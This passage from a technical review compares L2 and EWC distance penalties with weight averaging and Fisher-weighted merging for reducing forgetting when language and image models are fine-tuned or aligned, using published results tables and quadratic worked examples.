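| DPO with 5% replay | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.672 |
| COPR | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.679 |

L2 cut forgetting from 0.043 to 0.024 by the paper's measure, but the model's final average on the first two tasks was the same as without a penalty. It forgot less because it had learned less. EWC did slightly better, with forgetting of 0.013 and a final average 0.010 higher than without a penalty. Because a model that learns nothing also shows no forgetting, a forgetting score is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model first learned the tasks.

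The higher scores on the third task are odd, because no later training could have erased that task and a penalty should make it harder to learn. *COPR* does not explain this, and its results table has other irregularities. The printed overall average for fine-tuning without a penalty is 0.720, although its three scores average 0.708. The margins of error for L2 and EWC are also identical in five columns, which may be a copying mistake. Differences of 0.01 in this table are therefore weak evidence.

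With 1% of the earlier data replayed in every baseline, Zhang and colleagues found that L2 averaged 0.807 over the three tasks, with forgetting of 0.031, and EWC averaged 0.817, with forgetting of 0.026. Their table has no run without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether either penalty helped. EWC scored higher than L2 in both papers, by 0.010 in this one and 0.008 in the second. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also found a small advantage for Fisher weighting in their photograph experiments.

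COPR scored higher than both penalties, at 0.774 in the second paper and up to 0.863 in the first. It keeps the model's preferences among stored answers close to those it should have learned on each earlier task. But COPR also learns from rankings of several answers, while the penalized models were trained on only the best answer. DPO with replay, which also learns from rejected answers, beat both penalties too, so some of COPR's lead probably comes from better training data. Adding EWC to DPO or to COPR's training loss would have been a fairer test, but neither paper reports one.

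### EWC over eight tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable result for EWC in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. They trained four models on eight tasks in turn, including science questions, financial classification, meeting summaries, German, Chinese and code. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and they ran the tasks in three different orders. After training, they tested the models on all eight tasks, on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test.

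Their own method, SVC, splits each weight matrix into many simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It estimates how much changing a component's directions would help the new task and how much it would disturb the model's processing of general text. Training can adjust the strength of every component but change the directions of only the most promising ones.

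The table gives averages over the three orders, with the GSM8K score first and the average on the eight new tasks second.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Gemma2-9B-it | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 3.4 / 29.7 | 1.4 / 17.3 | 4.2 / 34.3 | 21.6 / 48.3 |
| EWC | 4.0 / 34.7 | 1.7 / 18.4 | 3.9 / 38.1 | 21.5 / 47.8 |
| LoRA | 34.1 / 40.8 | 21.0 / 44.2 | 44.6 / 51.2 | 70.9 / 47.8 |
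| SVC | 50.0 / 49.8 | 37.1 / 47.3 | 74.9 / 53.7 | 71.2 / 57.2 |

EWC made almost no difference to GSM8K scores in any of the four models. On HumanEval, Llama3-8B scored 0 with EWC in two task orders and 2.4 in the third, compared with about 30 for SVC. EWC did somewhat better at preserving the eight tasks themselves, as performance on earlier tasks fell less with it than without it in eight of the twelve combinations of model and order. But overall results varied a lot. For Llama3-8B, EWC's final average on the eight tasks was six points below ordinary fine-tuning in one order and almost 17 points above it in another.

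This seems to contradict the Gemma2 study, where EWC preserved mathematical ability. One likely reason for the difference is that the penalty was too weak. If every weight has some Fisher information, a large enough λ will freeze the model and preserve all of its mathematical ability, so a GSM8K score of 4 can't be the best EWC can do.

The other possible explanation is that the penalty may have protected the wrong skills. When a model is trained on a sequence of tasks, EWC usually estimates each weight's importance from the earlier tasks in that sequence. Training on the first task therefore has no penalty, and the model could lose much of its mathematical ability during that time. The replay results fit this explanation. When Llama3-8B was also trained on examples from earlier tasks throughout the sequence, its scores on those tasks fell by about two points or less, but its GSM8K score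 still ended below 4.

SVC also drew on useful information about the old skills. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated forgetting for SVC from 30,000 public texts, a third of them Python code, and HumanEval tests Python programming. The same texts could supply Fisher values for EWC. Comparing the methods with both using these texts would show whether SVC uses the information better or was only given more of it.

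### The problem of untuned baselines

Most of these papers include the penalty as a baseline, a standard method to compare with a new one. The table shows how much readers can learn from each study about the penalty's full range.

| Study | Penalty | Strengths with published results | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šliogeris and colleagues | EWC | Six, including zero | None |
| Sanyal and colleagues | L2 | One per model | LoRA, averaging, FLOW |
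| Zhang and colleagues | L2 and EWC | One each | DPO, COPR and others |
| *COPR* | L2 and EWC | One each | DPO, COPR and others |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | EWC | One per model and task order | LoRA, replay, SVC and others |

Only one study tests a penalty at a range of strengths, and it doesn't compare the penalty with another method. The studies that do make such comparisons show one strength at a time, so none of the studies gives a trade-off curve for a penalty next to one for another method, as Lin and colleagues did for L1 and L2.

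Testing a single λ is a poor way to judge a penalty because most values do very little or far too much. In the one-weight example where both tasks have the same curvature, λ = 0.01 avoids only 2% of the damage to the old task, while λ = 100 allows only 2% of the possible improvement on the new one. A researcher who tried only one of these values could conclude that the penalty was useless, although λ = 1 avoids 75% of the damage and allows 75% of the improvement.

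Guessing λ is especially risky with EWC, because the right value depends on how the researcher estimates the Fisher values and scales the loss. In the Gemma2 study, λ = 1,000 was too weak to preserve the model's mathematical skill, even though it sounds like a strong penalty. If Šliogeris and colleagues had tried only that value, they might have reported that EWC fails to preserve this skill.

Researchers also have reasons to put more work into their own method. They understand it better, and a paper is easier to publish if the new method wins. This need not be dishonest. The second *COPR* paper reports results for seven combinations of COPR's two main settings, but it gives no λ for L2 or EWC. COPR's average over the three tasks ranged from 0.694 to 0.774 across those combinations, and the paper's main comparison uses the best one. The worst one scored below both L2 (0.728) and EWC (0.736).

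Trying more settings can make a method look better even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose seven settings are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher picks the highest score on the same test used for the final comparison, it will be about 1.4 points too high on average. A baseline score from a single run isn't inflated in this way. Choosing the settings on separate validation data removes this advantage, but the method with more settings still has a better chance of including a good one.

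The rule for choosing λ also affects how well a penalty appears to work. If researchers pick the λ with the best score on the new task, they often get a weak penalty, which then appears to protect old skills badly. A fairer rule is to set the same minimum score on the new task for every method and, among the settings that meet it, choose the one that best preserves old skills. Each penalty strength needs its own training run, so researchers have a practical reason to test penalties less thoroughly than weight averaging.

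Poor tuning can't explain every disappointing result. Wiest tuned λ for each Fisher-weighted penalty on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but still recovered little of what the model had forgotten. The L2 penalty in the mathematics experiments, however, did well with a single value of λ, in a paper promoting another method. If that value was poorly chosen, a better one would strengthen the case for the penalty.

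## How is averaging two models related to penalising distance?

Most of the studies above treat weight averaging and distance penalties as rivals, but both methods pull the trained weights back toward the anchor. They differ mainly in when they pull. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, test a method that lies between the two. It interrupts training at regular intervals, replaces the current weights with

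θ ← βθ0 + (1 − β)θ

and continues training from there. Here β is the anchor's share of the mixture, so β = 1 − α in the usual averaging formula. With a single interruption at the end, this is ordinary model averaging. With an interruption after every step, it is an L2 penalty.

### Averaging after every step

Rearranging a plain gradient step on a loss with an L2 penalty gives

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλ(θ − θ0) = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ0 − η∇L(θ)

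Now suppose that training takes a step on the new loss alone, with step size s, and then averages the result with the anchor:

θ ← (1 − β)[θ − s∇L(θ)] + βθ0 = (1 − β)θ + βθ0 − (1 − β)s∇L(θ)

The two updates are identical if β = ηλ, s = η/(1 − ηλ) and ηλ is less than 1. The step size s has to be slightly larger than η because averaging also shrinks the step that training has just taken.

For example, take a weight at 0.5 with its anchor at 0, a gradient of −2, η = 0.01 and λ = 1. The penalized step moves the weight to 0.5 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.515. The averaging method first takes a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0101, which brings the weight to 0.5202, and then mixes in 1% of the anchor, which brings it to 0.515.

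Kleiman and colleagues state this result for plain gradient descent. Under Adam, by the same algebra, averaging after every step is equivalent to the decoupled pull described earlier, not to a penalty inside the loss, because the pull doesn't enter Adam's running averages. The usual decoupled pull also weakens as the learning rate falls during a run, while the pull from averaging with a fixed β does not.

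### One average at the end

The equivalence does not hold for a single average at the end of training. Under a penalty, training computes each gradient at weights that earlier pulls have already moved toward the anchor. Weights that matter a lot to the new task have steep gradients there, which undo most of the pull, while the others stay near the anchor. With a single final average, training follows the unpenalised path, and no gradient step comes after the pull to restore the weights that matter.

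In the earlier one-weight example with λ = 1, the penalty left a weight with curvature 10 at 0.91 and a weight with curvature 0.1 at 0.09. An unpenalized run that converges takes both weights to 1, and an equal average then puts both at 0.5. Any other α also gives the two weights the same value, so averaging can't reproduce the penalty's result.

A single average does solve a penalty problem of its own. If z stands for the weights just before averaging, the average is the exact minimum of

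½ ‖θ − z‖² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ0‖², with λ = β/(1 − β)

An equal average corresponds to λ = 1. This objective replaces the new loss with the squared distance from the trained weights, so averaging after training treats the new loss as quadratic, with the same curvature for every weight. RecAdam makes the same assumption about the old loss.

The timing of averaging also changes how strongly it pulls the weights toward their pretrained values. Kleiman and colleagues use a simple model in which each quarter of training adds the same change to the weights. If each quarter adds 1, the weights end at a distance of 4 from their pretrained values without averaging. The table extends their calculation to other schedules.

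| Schedule | Anchor's share β in each average | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| One average at the end | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Four averages, same total pull | 0.159 | 2.64 |
| 740 averages, same total pull | 0.0009 | 2.88 |
| Four averages, stronger total pull | 0.5 | 0.94 |

"Same total pull" means that the averages would together halve a displacement if no training came between them. Spreading the same pull over a run weakens its effect, because the early averages can't undo changes that training hasn't made yet. But halving the displacement four times is much stronger than halving it once, and some of the experiments compare these two schedules.

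### Repeated averaging in language models

Kleiman and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and then on law. The anchor was the mathematics-trained model, which made up half of each average unless the table lists a different share. Each cell shows the GSM8K score, then the score on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B |
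|---|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 42 / 21 | 60 / 26 | 38 / 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 / 64 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 76 |
| One final average, equal shares | 0.2 / 61 | 1 / 81 | 5 / 74 |
| One final average, 75% anchor | 10 / 55 | not reported | 27 / 42 |
| Four averages during training | 46 / 53 | 35 / 79 | 31 / 67 |
| Replay of mathematics, 10% | 49 / 46 | 51 / 79 | 33 / 72 |

The table leaves out two other law tests because they are less informative. On one, about unfair terms of service, Llama often scores 13% and Pythia 87%. These figures add up to 100%, so each model was probably giving every clause the same answer.

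Repeated averaging preserved far more mathematical ability than one equal average, but it also pulled the model much harder towards the anchor. A single average that gives the anchor 75% of the weight is a fairer comparison. For Pythia, that average lies 22.7 units from the anchor, close to the 24.2 units that Kleiman and colleagues measured for four averages. Repeated averaging still scored higher on both mathematics and law, so the strength of the pull can't explain the whole gain, although each figure comes from a single run.

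Repeated averaging lost its advantage when the second subject was programming. After Pythia learned mathematics and then code, averaging the models equally once gave 33% on GSM8K and 6% on HumanEval, and averaging twice during training gave the same scores. Llama 2 learned code first and then mathematics. Averaging equally once gave 18% on code and 49% on mathematics, while averaging twice gave 17% and 44%. Averaging four times raised the code score to 22% but lowered the mathematics score to 36%. Repeated averaging helped most where a single average had recovered almost nothing.

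A later experiment with Qwen3-1.7B used the same total pull for both schedules and repeated each run with three random seeds. Its law score is the average of all three tests.

| Method | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.1 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| One final average | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Four averages during training | 72.3 | 90.4 |

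Averaging four times raised the law score by two points without lowering the mathematics score. However, halving the learning rate instead gave almost the same result. Over five seeds, repeated averaging scored only 0.7 points higher on mathematics and 0.1 higher on law than halving the learning rate. In a separate series of four classification tasks, its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 10.3 points to 1.1 once Kleiman and colleagues had tuned the learning rates. Much of the benefit of averaging therefore seems to come from moving the weights less.

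They also averaged Qwen3 after every update, about 740 times in all. Since they trained with AdamW, this amounts to a decoupled L2 pull. Compared with averaging four times, this did somewhat worse on mathematics and somewhat better on law, so neither schedule was better overall. The simple model predicts the direction of this trade-off, because the same total pull leaves the weights farther from the anchor when it is spread over more updates.

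### When each method reaches the Pareto front

A model with two quadratic losses shows when each method should do best. Suppose that the old loss is ½Σa_iθ_i² and the new loss is ½Σb_i(θ_i − 1)². Every weight then has its anchor at 0 and its new optimum at 1, with curvature a_i for the old skills and b_i for the new task. Minimizing the new loss plus λ times the old one gives

θ_i = b_i/(b_i + λa_i)

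As λ varies, these weights trace the Pareto front. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result that also covers weights that interact. In *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) note that when both losses are convex, minimizing weighted sums of them reaches every point on the front.

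EWC follows this front exactly if its Fisher values equal the old curvatures a_i. The L2 penalty moves each weight by the fraction b_i/(b_i + λ), which lies on the front only if all the a_i are equal. Averaging moves every weight by the same fraction α, so it lies on the front only if a_i is proportional to b_i. Toure and colleagues showed that in this case the best compromises form a straight line between the two optima, which is the line averaging follows.

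An invented example with two weights shows how large the differences are. Let b = (10, 1), and suppose each method uses the strength that lowers the new loss from 5.5 at the anchor to 1.375. The last three columns show the old loss for three choices of a, where lower is better.

| Method | Weights settle at | a = (10, 1) | a = (1, 1) | a = (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.375 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
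| L2 penalty | 0.56 and 0.11 | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| EWC with exact curvatures | depends on a | 1.375 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Penalty with importance (1, 10) | 0.58 and 0.01 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the same weight matters most to both tasks, averaging does as well as exact EWC and better than L2. The penalty in the last row does worst in this case because it relies on a wrong estimate of which weight matters. A developer who estimates Fisher values on the wrong data could therefore do worse than with a plain L2 penalty.

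L2 is the best method when the old skills depend equally on both weights. Averaging does worse than L2 there, and far worse in the last column, where the old skills depend mostly on a weight that matters little for the new task. Averaging moves that weight halfway to 1 for little benefit, while L2 leaves it near the anchor.

The gap between averaging and L2 can grow when many weights have low curvature. Suppose there are ten low-curvature weights instead of one, and a = b for every weight. An equal average then gives an old loss of 2.5. At the same new loss, L2 gives an old loss of 3.88, because it restrains the ten low-curvature weights too much and the first weight too little.

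The example assumes that both losses are quadratic, that weights don't interact, that the anchor minimizes the old loss and that training reaches the new optimum. The last assumption is doubtful for RLHF, which often stops while the reward is still rising. The example also covers only a single average taken after training. With repeated averaging, training on the new task continues between averages, so the weights can end up off the straight line between the two models.

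### Fisher-weighted merging

Averaging can also give each weight its own mixture. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, approximate each model's posterior by a Gaussian, as EWC does for the old model, and look for the weights that are most probable under both. With θ1 for the trained weights, the solution is

θ_i = [w F0_i θ0_i + (1 − w) F1_i θ1_i] / [w F0_i + (1 − w) F1_i]

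F0 is the Fisher information of the earlier model on its data, F1 is the Fisher information of the trained model on the new data, and w sets the balance between them. If all the Fisher values are equal, this is plain averaging with α = 1 − w.

In the quadratic example, F0 = a and F1 = b, so the formula becomes b_i/(b_i + λa_i) with λ = w/(1 − w). Fisher-weighted merging therefore traces the same Pareto front as exact EWC. Like plain averaging, it needs only one training run for the whole curve, but it approximates both the old and new losses, whereas EWC approximates only the old loss and trains on the real new one.

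Kleiman and colleagues start with the penalty and show how it leads to averaging. If training takes a step on the new loss and then a separate step on the EWC penalty with λ = 1, the second step averages each weight with its anchor, giving the anchor a share of ηF0_i. Ordinary EWC computes both gradients at the same point, so it only approximates Fisher-weighted averaging after every step, but the difference is small when ηF0_i is small.

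### Tests on handwritten digits

Kleiman and colleagues directly compared averaging with the L2 and EWC penalties only on a small network, which learned to label even digits and then odd ones. They varied the strength of each penalty and the proportions and frequency of averaging. L2 gave a better trade-off than EWC, and the best averaging settings beat both. Since averaging after every plain gradient step is an L2 penalty, any real advantage over L2 must come from other features, such as the longer gaps between averages.

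An earlier study shows how much the ranking depends on the tasks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching*, tested plain averaging and a Fisher-weighted version on two digit problems. In one, the network learned different digits in turn. In the other, it learned the same digits with their pixels shuffled in different ways. These are the average accuracies at tuned settings:

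| Method | Different digits | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.3 | about 95.5 |
| L2 penalty | 85.8 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 52.7 | about 98.2 |
| Plain averaging | 91.9 | 95.0 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 92.0 | 98.1 |

The two approximate figures come from the original EWC paper, so the comparison on shuffled pixels is less direct. Still, the ranking fits the quadratic model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that heavily shuffled tasks rely on different weights in the early layers, where plain averaging should do badly and EWC well. Different digits share many strokes, so the two tasks probably rely on similar weights, which favors averaging.

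EWC's failure on different digits does not fit the model, in which exact EWC can never do worse than L2. EWC's best λ was 600 million, which suggests that the Fisher values were tiny, as they are when a network makes very confident predictions. Fisher-weighted averaging is less sensitive to this problem because it depends on the ratio between two sets of Fisher values, which stays the same if confidence shrinks both by the same factor. It reached 91.5% on different digits with equal shares and no tuning.

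Lee, Kim and colleagues also combined the methods. Training with a weak L2 penalty before plain averaging raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.6% on different digits and from 95.0% to 95.9% on shuffled pixels. The best mixtures then gave the new network a larger share, presumably because the penalty had already kept it closer to the old one.

### Fisher-weighted merging in larger models

Matena and Raffel tested their formula on an image classifier by merging its pretrained weights with fine-tuned ones at eleven values of w. Fisher weighting gave a better trade-off between accuracy on ordinary and unusual images than plain averaging did. At the mixture with the best accuracy on unusual images, Fisher weighting scored about one percentage point higher on ordinary ones.

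The gains were less consistent for language models. Matena and Raffel merged versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on scientific texts with a version that had received further pretraining in the same field. Fisher weighting scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than plain averaging on two tasks and 0.4 lower on a third. All three differences were within the variation between runs.

Estimating the Fisher values takes roughly as much computation as training on the same examples, but a small sample can be enough. In one test with BERT, estimates from 256 examples gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the full training set. When a weight's Fisher values are close to zero in both models, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so Matena and Raffel keep the weight's value from one chosen model.

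The best Fisher estimate for merging may differ from the best one for EWC. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that the empirical Fisher worked better for merging than the version that averages over the model's own outputs, whereas van de Ven found the exact version better for EWC on photographs. Li, Dangel and colleagues merged models fine-tuned on eight datasets and got considerably better results with Adam's record of squared gradients than with the ordinary Fisher estimate. The advantage could shrink when the models had not finished training, probably because Adam had run for too few steps.

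Later work uses Fisher-weighted averaging in continual learning. CoFiMA, the method in *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023), applies it each time a model finishes a task. *Model Merging* (2026) still presents Fisher weighting as the standard example of merging by optimization.

In RLHF, a developer could estimate F0 on old text and F1 on answers to the alignment prompts, then compute a trade-off curve from one training run. But F1 would measure how strongly the weights affect the model's output probabilities, not the reward. A weight that changes only the wording of an answer could have a high Fisher value and almost no effect on the reward, and merging would then preserve its new value for little benefit.

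## Why does averaging often do better than a penalty?

One possible reason, from the quadratic example, is that averaging works well when the same weights matter most to both the old skills and the new task. Lin and colleagues argue that the models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features of the input, and that the averaged model can use both sets. Penalties may also hold back learning, or averaging may look better mainly because it takes much less compute to tune.

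### Feature diversity

Lin and colleagues base their argument on a simplified classifier that adds up evidence from many features. To recognize a dog, it might use the animal's shape and fur texture. Each feature fails with probability p, and a feature that fails points to a random class. Two models each use n features and share n_o of them. The gain from averaging is the averaged model's accuracy on each task minus the accuracy of the model trained for that task, averaged over the two tasks.

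Proposition 5.1 compares this gain when the two tasks have the same classes (ξ₁) and when they have no classes in common (ξ₂):

ξ₁ − ξ₂ = F(√2 (1−p) n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1−p)√n) ≥ 0

F is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy, and the last term is the accuracy of one model alone. The proof shows that ξ₂ is zero, so the right-hand side is the whole gain for similar tasks. Averaging multiplies the strength of the evidence by √(2n/(n + n_o)), which is 1.41 if the models share no features and 1 if they share all.

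With two classes, 100 features per model and p = 0.9, each model alone is right about 84% of the time. By the formula, averaging raises this to 92% if the models share no features and to 88% if they share half.

However, the formula seems to describe averaging the two models' outputs, not their weights. Under Lin and colleagues' definition of weight averaging, a shared feature counts four times as much as an unshared one, because it doubles in both the feature selection and the classifier. With those proportions, the calculation still gives 92% when the models share no features, but only 84%, which is no gain, when they share half. RLHF starts from θ0, so the models before and after it probably share most of their features, in which case the predicted benefit is small or absent.

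The proposition also compares the average only with the two models that went into it, and not with a penalized model, which might combine old and new features just as well. It therefore addresses when averaging helps, but doesn't show that averaging should beat a penalty.

### Averaging only some layers

The simplified classifier has one layer of features, while OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers. Lin and colleagues reasoned that early layers represent basic things, such as word meanings, that most tasks need. Tasks look more alike in those layers, so averaging should help most there.

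To test this, Lin and colleagues split the model into layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26. They averaged one part with its weights from before RLHF and left the other two unchanged. Averaging the early layers improved both the reward and the old skills. They saw the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

The result fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that RLHF changed the early layers in ways that did nothing for the reward and damaged other skills. If so, undoing some of those changes would help on both counts. An L2 penalty on layers 1–8 alone might then work too, but the study didn't include one.

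Lin and colleagues built Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) on this finding. It gives each of the three parts its own α while keeping the mean of the three fixed. They choose the ratios that make the averaged model most likely to produce a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the model after RLHF. This requires no data on the old skills. On OpenLLaMA-3B, HMA gave a better trade-off curve than plain averaging. Splitting the model into six or nine parts raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

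Choosing averaging ratios with data from one old skill can leave other old skills poorly preserved. Lin and colleagues used a rival method, AdaMerging, to set a separate ratio for each of the 26 layers with labeled reading-comprehension data, and it preserved commonsense question answering poorly. Fisher-weighted penalties carry the same risk.

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two public models with about 7 billion weights. They measured the models' win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

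| Model | Win rate | Reading | Commonsense | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten answers. The table also has no row for plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from treating the layers differently.

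The Zephyr-7B-β result used α = 0.2, the value that Lin and colleagues recommend in general. Again, this could mean 80% or 20% old weights, but two results point to 20%. First, the win rate in the table is higher, which would be surprising for a mostly unaligned mixture. Second, in other tests, they beat the plain averaging curve by giving the early layers a higher α than the late ones. Given their finding about early layers, this makes more sense if a higher α means more of the old weights. A developer following their advice should therefore try both 20% and 80% old weights, which takes only one extra round of evaluation.

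### A direct test on image models

The clearest comparison of averaging with an L2 penalty comes from image classification. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They call this method WiSE-FT. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five other test sets with the same kinds of objects, including sketches, sculptures and photographs chosen to be difficult. These are the results for one of the smaller CLIP models:

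| Share of fine-tuned weights (α) | ImageNet | Average of the other five sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

An equal mixture did better than the fine-tuned model on both measures, and better than the original model too. Wortsman and colleagues then tried to reach the same curve by varying the learning rate and the length of training, and by adding an L2 penalty toward the original weights at a range of strengths. None of these matched the best averaging results. Only an exponential moving average did, and it also averages weights.

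This agrees with the later CLIP experiments by Tian and colleagues, in which a uniform L2 penalty failed to improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles. But there are two reasons for caution. First, Wortsman and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, and their main runs used AdamW. If the penalized runs also used AdamW, it rescaled the penalty's pull on each weight, and a decoupled pull might have done better. Second, accuracy on the five other test sets rose above the original model's 58.1, so it partly reflects learning ImageNet's categories as well as keeping old skills.

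The image experiments also provide some direct evidence for feature diversity. Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the final layer, a linear classifier. In that case, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the original and fine-tuned models' scores for each class. The two models often made different mistakes, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet while the original was more confident on the other images.

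Averaging is useful because the original and fine-tuned models differ in confidence. Suppose that, for a sketch, the original model scores the right label 3 points above a wrong one, while the fine-tuned model scores that wrong label 1 point above the right one. Between those two labels, the average puts the right one ahead by 1 point. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model would more often be the more confident one, so its top label would more often win.

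Even so, the average of two linear classifiers is also a linear classifier. A single training run could in principle reach the same good weights that averaging produced, but training with the L2 penalty did not do so in practice.

### Does a penalty hold back learning?

A penalty opposes the new task at every step after the first, whereas averaging lets training finish before pulling the weights back. It is tempting to conclude that penalized models are undertrained, but the one-weight example shows that this is only partly right. With a curvature of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves as follows:

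| Gradient steps | No penalty | L2 penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The penalized weight has stopped moving by the end of training, so more training would not help, although a smaller λ would. The penalty has changed where training ends up, and whether that point is better or worse than an average depends on the curvatures of the two losses.

The argument is stronger if the new loss has several valleys, because a penalty could then keep the weights in a shallow valley near the anchor while free training reached a deeper one. But the straight line back to the anchor might cross a ridge between the valleys, and an average on that ridge would have a high loss. Averaging therefore works only if free training finds better weights with no such ridge between them and the anchor. Wortsman and colleagues found no sign of one. At every α they tried, the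 averaged model's accuracy was at least as high as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. For the equal mixture in the table above, that weighted average is 74.8% on ImageNet, and the mixture scored 81.7%.

The moving average provides a useful clue. After each step, this method updates a separate copy of the weights, μ:

μ ← βμ + (1−β)θ

Training continues from the weights θ, so the averaging never interferes with it. If the average μ starts at the anchor, the anchor's share of μ after T steps is β^T, or 37% for β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps. Results from this method followed the WiSE-FT curve. Lower learning rates, shorter training and the L2 penalty all restrict training itself, and their results fell below the curve.

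This supports the idea that restricting training is costly, but averaging also removes noise. A moving average without the extra share for the anchor improved accuracy on ImageNet and on the other images as well. Suppose that a weight should move to 1, but random errors in training spread its final value around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With curvature b, the expected new loss after averaging with an anchor at 0 is

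½b[(1−α)² + 0.25α²]

This is 0.125b for the trained model (α = 1) and 0.1b at α = 0.8. A small step back toward the anchor then improves performance even on the new task, which could be why some mixtures beat the fully trained model. But a penalty can also reduce noise, so this alone doesn't explain why averaging would be better.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) reports a similar pattern with several rewards. It compares training one model on a weighted sum of the rewards with training a separate model for each reward and then averaging the models. The weighted sum resembles a penalty, which adds a second goal to the training loss. Averaging was occasionally better, and the paper speculates that reduced variance is a reason.

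Evidence from language models is mixed. The L2 penalty in Sanyal and colleagues' mathematics experiments hardly held back learning at all.

### The cost of tuning

Tracing a penalty's trade-off curve takes a lot of compute because every λ needs its own training run. Suppose that one training run takes as much compute as 100 evaluations. Training and testing a model at five values of λ then takes the compute of 505 evaluations, while training one model and testing 21 mixtures takes that of 121. Averaging therefore gives about four times as many points for about a quarter of the compute, and a denser curve is more likely to include settings close to the best.

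Training runs also vary by chance. Each point on a penalty's curve comes from a separate run, so one unlucky run can make a good λ look bad. The mixtures all share one run, so their curve is smooth, but a lucky or unlucky run affects all of it. The variation can be large in RLHF. Lin and colleagues trained their final PPO setup with three random seeds and kept the best model.

Averaging takes little compute to tune, which probably helped it in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but that can't fully explain its advantage. In their linear-classifier tests, Wortsman and colleagues tried 22 strengths of the L2 penalty, from 0.00000001 to 500, and 21 values of α. Averaging still matched or beat every alternative, and the penalty was usually slightly worse than distillation. A linear classifier's loss also has only one valley, so training with the penalty can't have got stuck in the wrong one.

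Averaging also seems to need less tuning. Across two CLIP models and two types of fine-tuning, the best α improved the combined score for ImageNet and the other images by at most 0.4 points over an equal mixture. Ordinary training settings mattered much more. Two learning rates could give ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies on the other images that differed by as much as 8 points, which a developer who tuned only for the new task would not have noticed.

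A fairer comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute. It could also combine them by averaging each penalized model with the anchor, so that every training run produces a whole curve.

### Averaging during preference training

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* compares averaging weights once, after training, to using an optimizer that merges them at every step. The models in the table below were all trained with DPO on the same preference data. Each cell shows the average over 12 general benchmarks, then the AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

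| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | One average afterwards | Merging at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 41.8 / 4.0 | 41.8 / 4.8 | 42.0 / 3.8 | 42.3 / 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.3 / 10.7 | 58.4 / 11.7 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 59.5 / 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.7 / 22.9 | 58.0 / 24.1 | 56.8 / 24.1 | 59.3 / 25.7 |

For both Qwen models, averaging lowered the AlpacaEval score to slightly below its level before DPO and barely improved the benchmark scores. But DPO had not lowered the benchmark average of any of these models, so there was no overall loss for averaging to reduce. When DPO did weaken a particular skill, averaging sometimes restored it. The smaller Qwen model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 after DPO, and averaging brought it back to 70.5.

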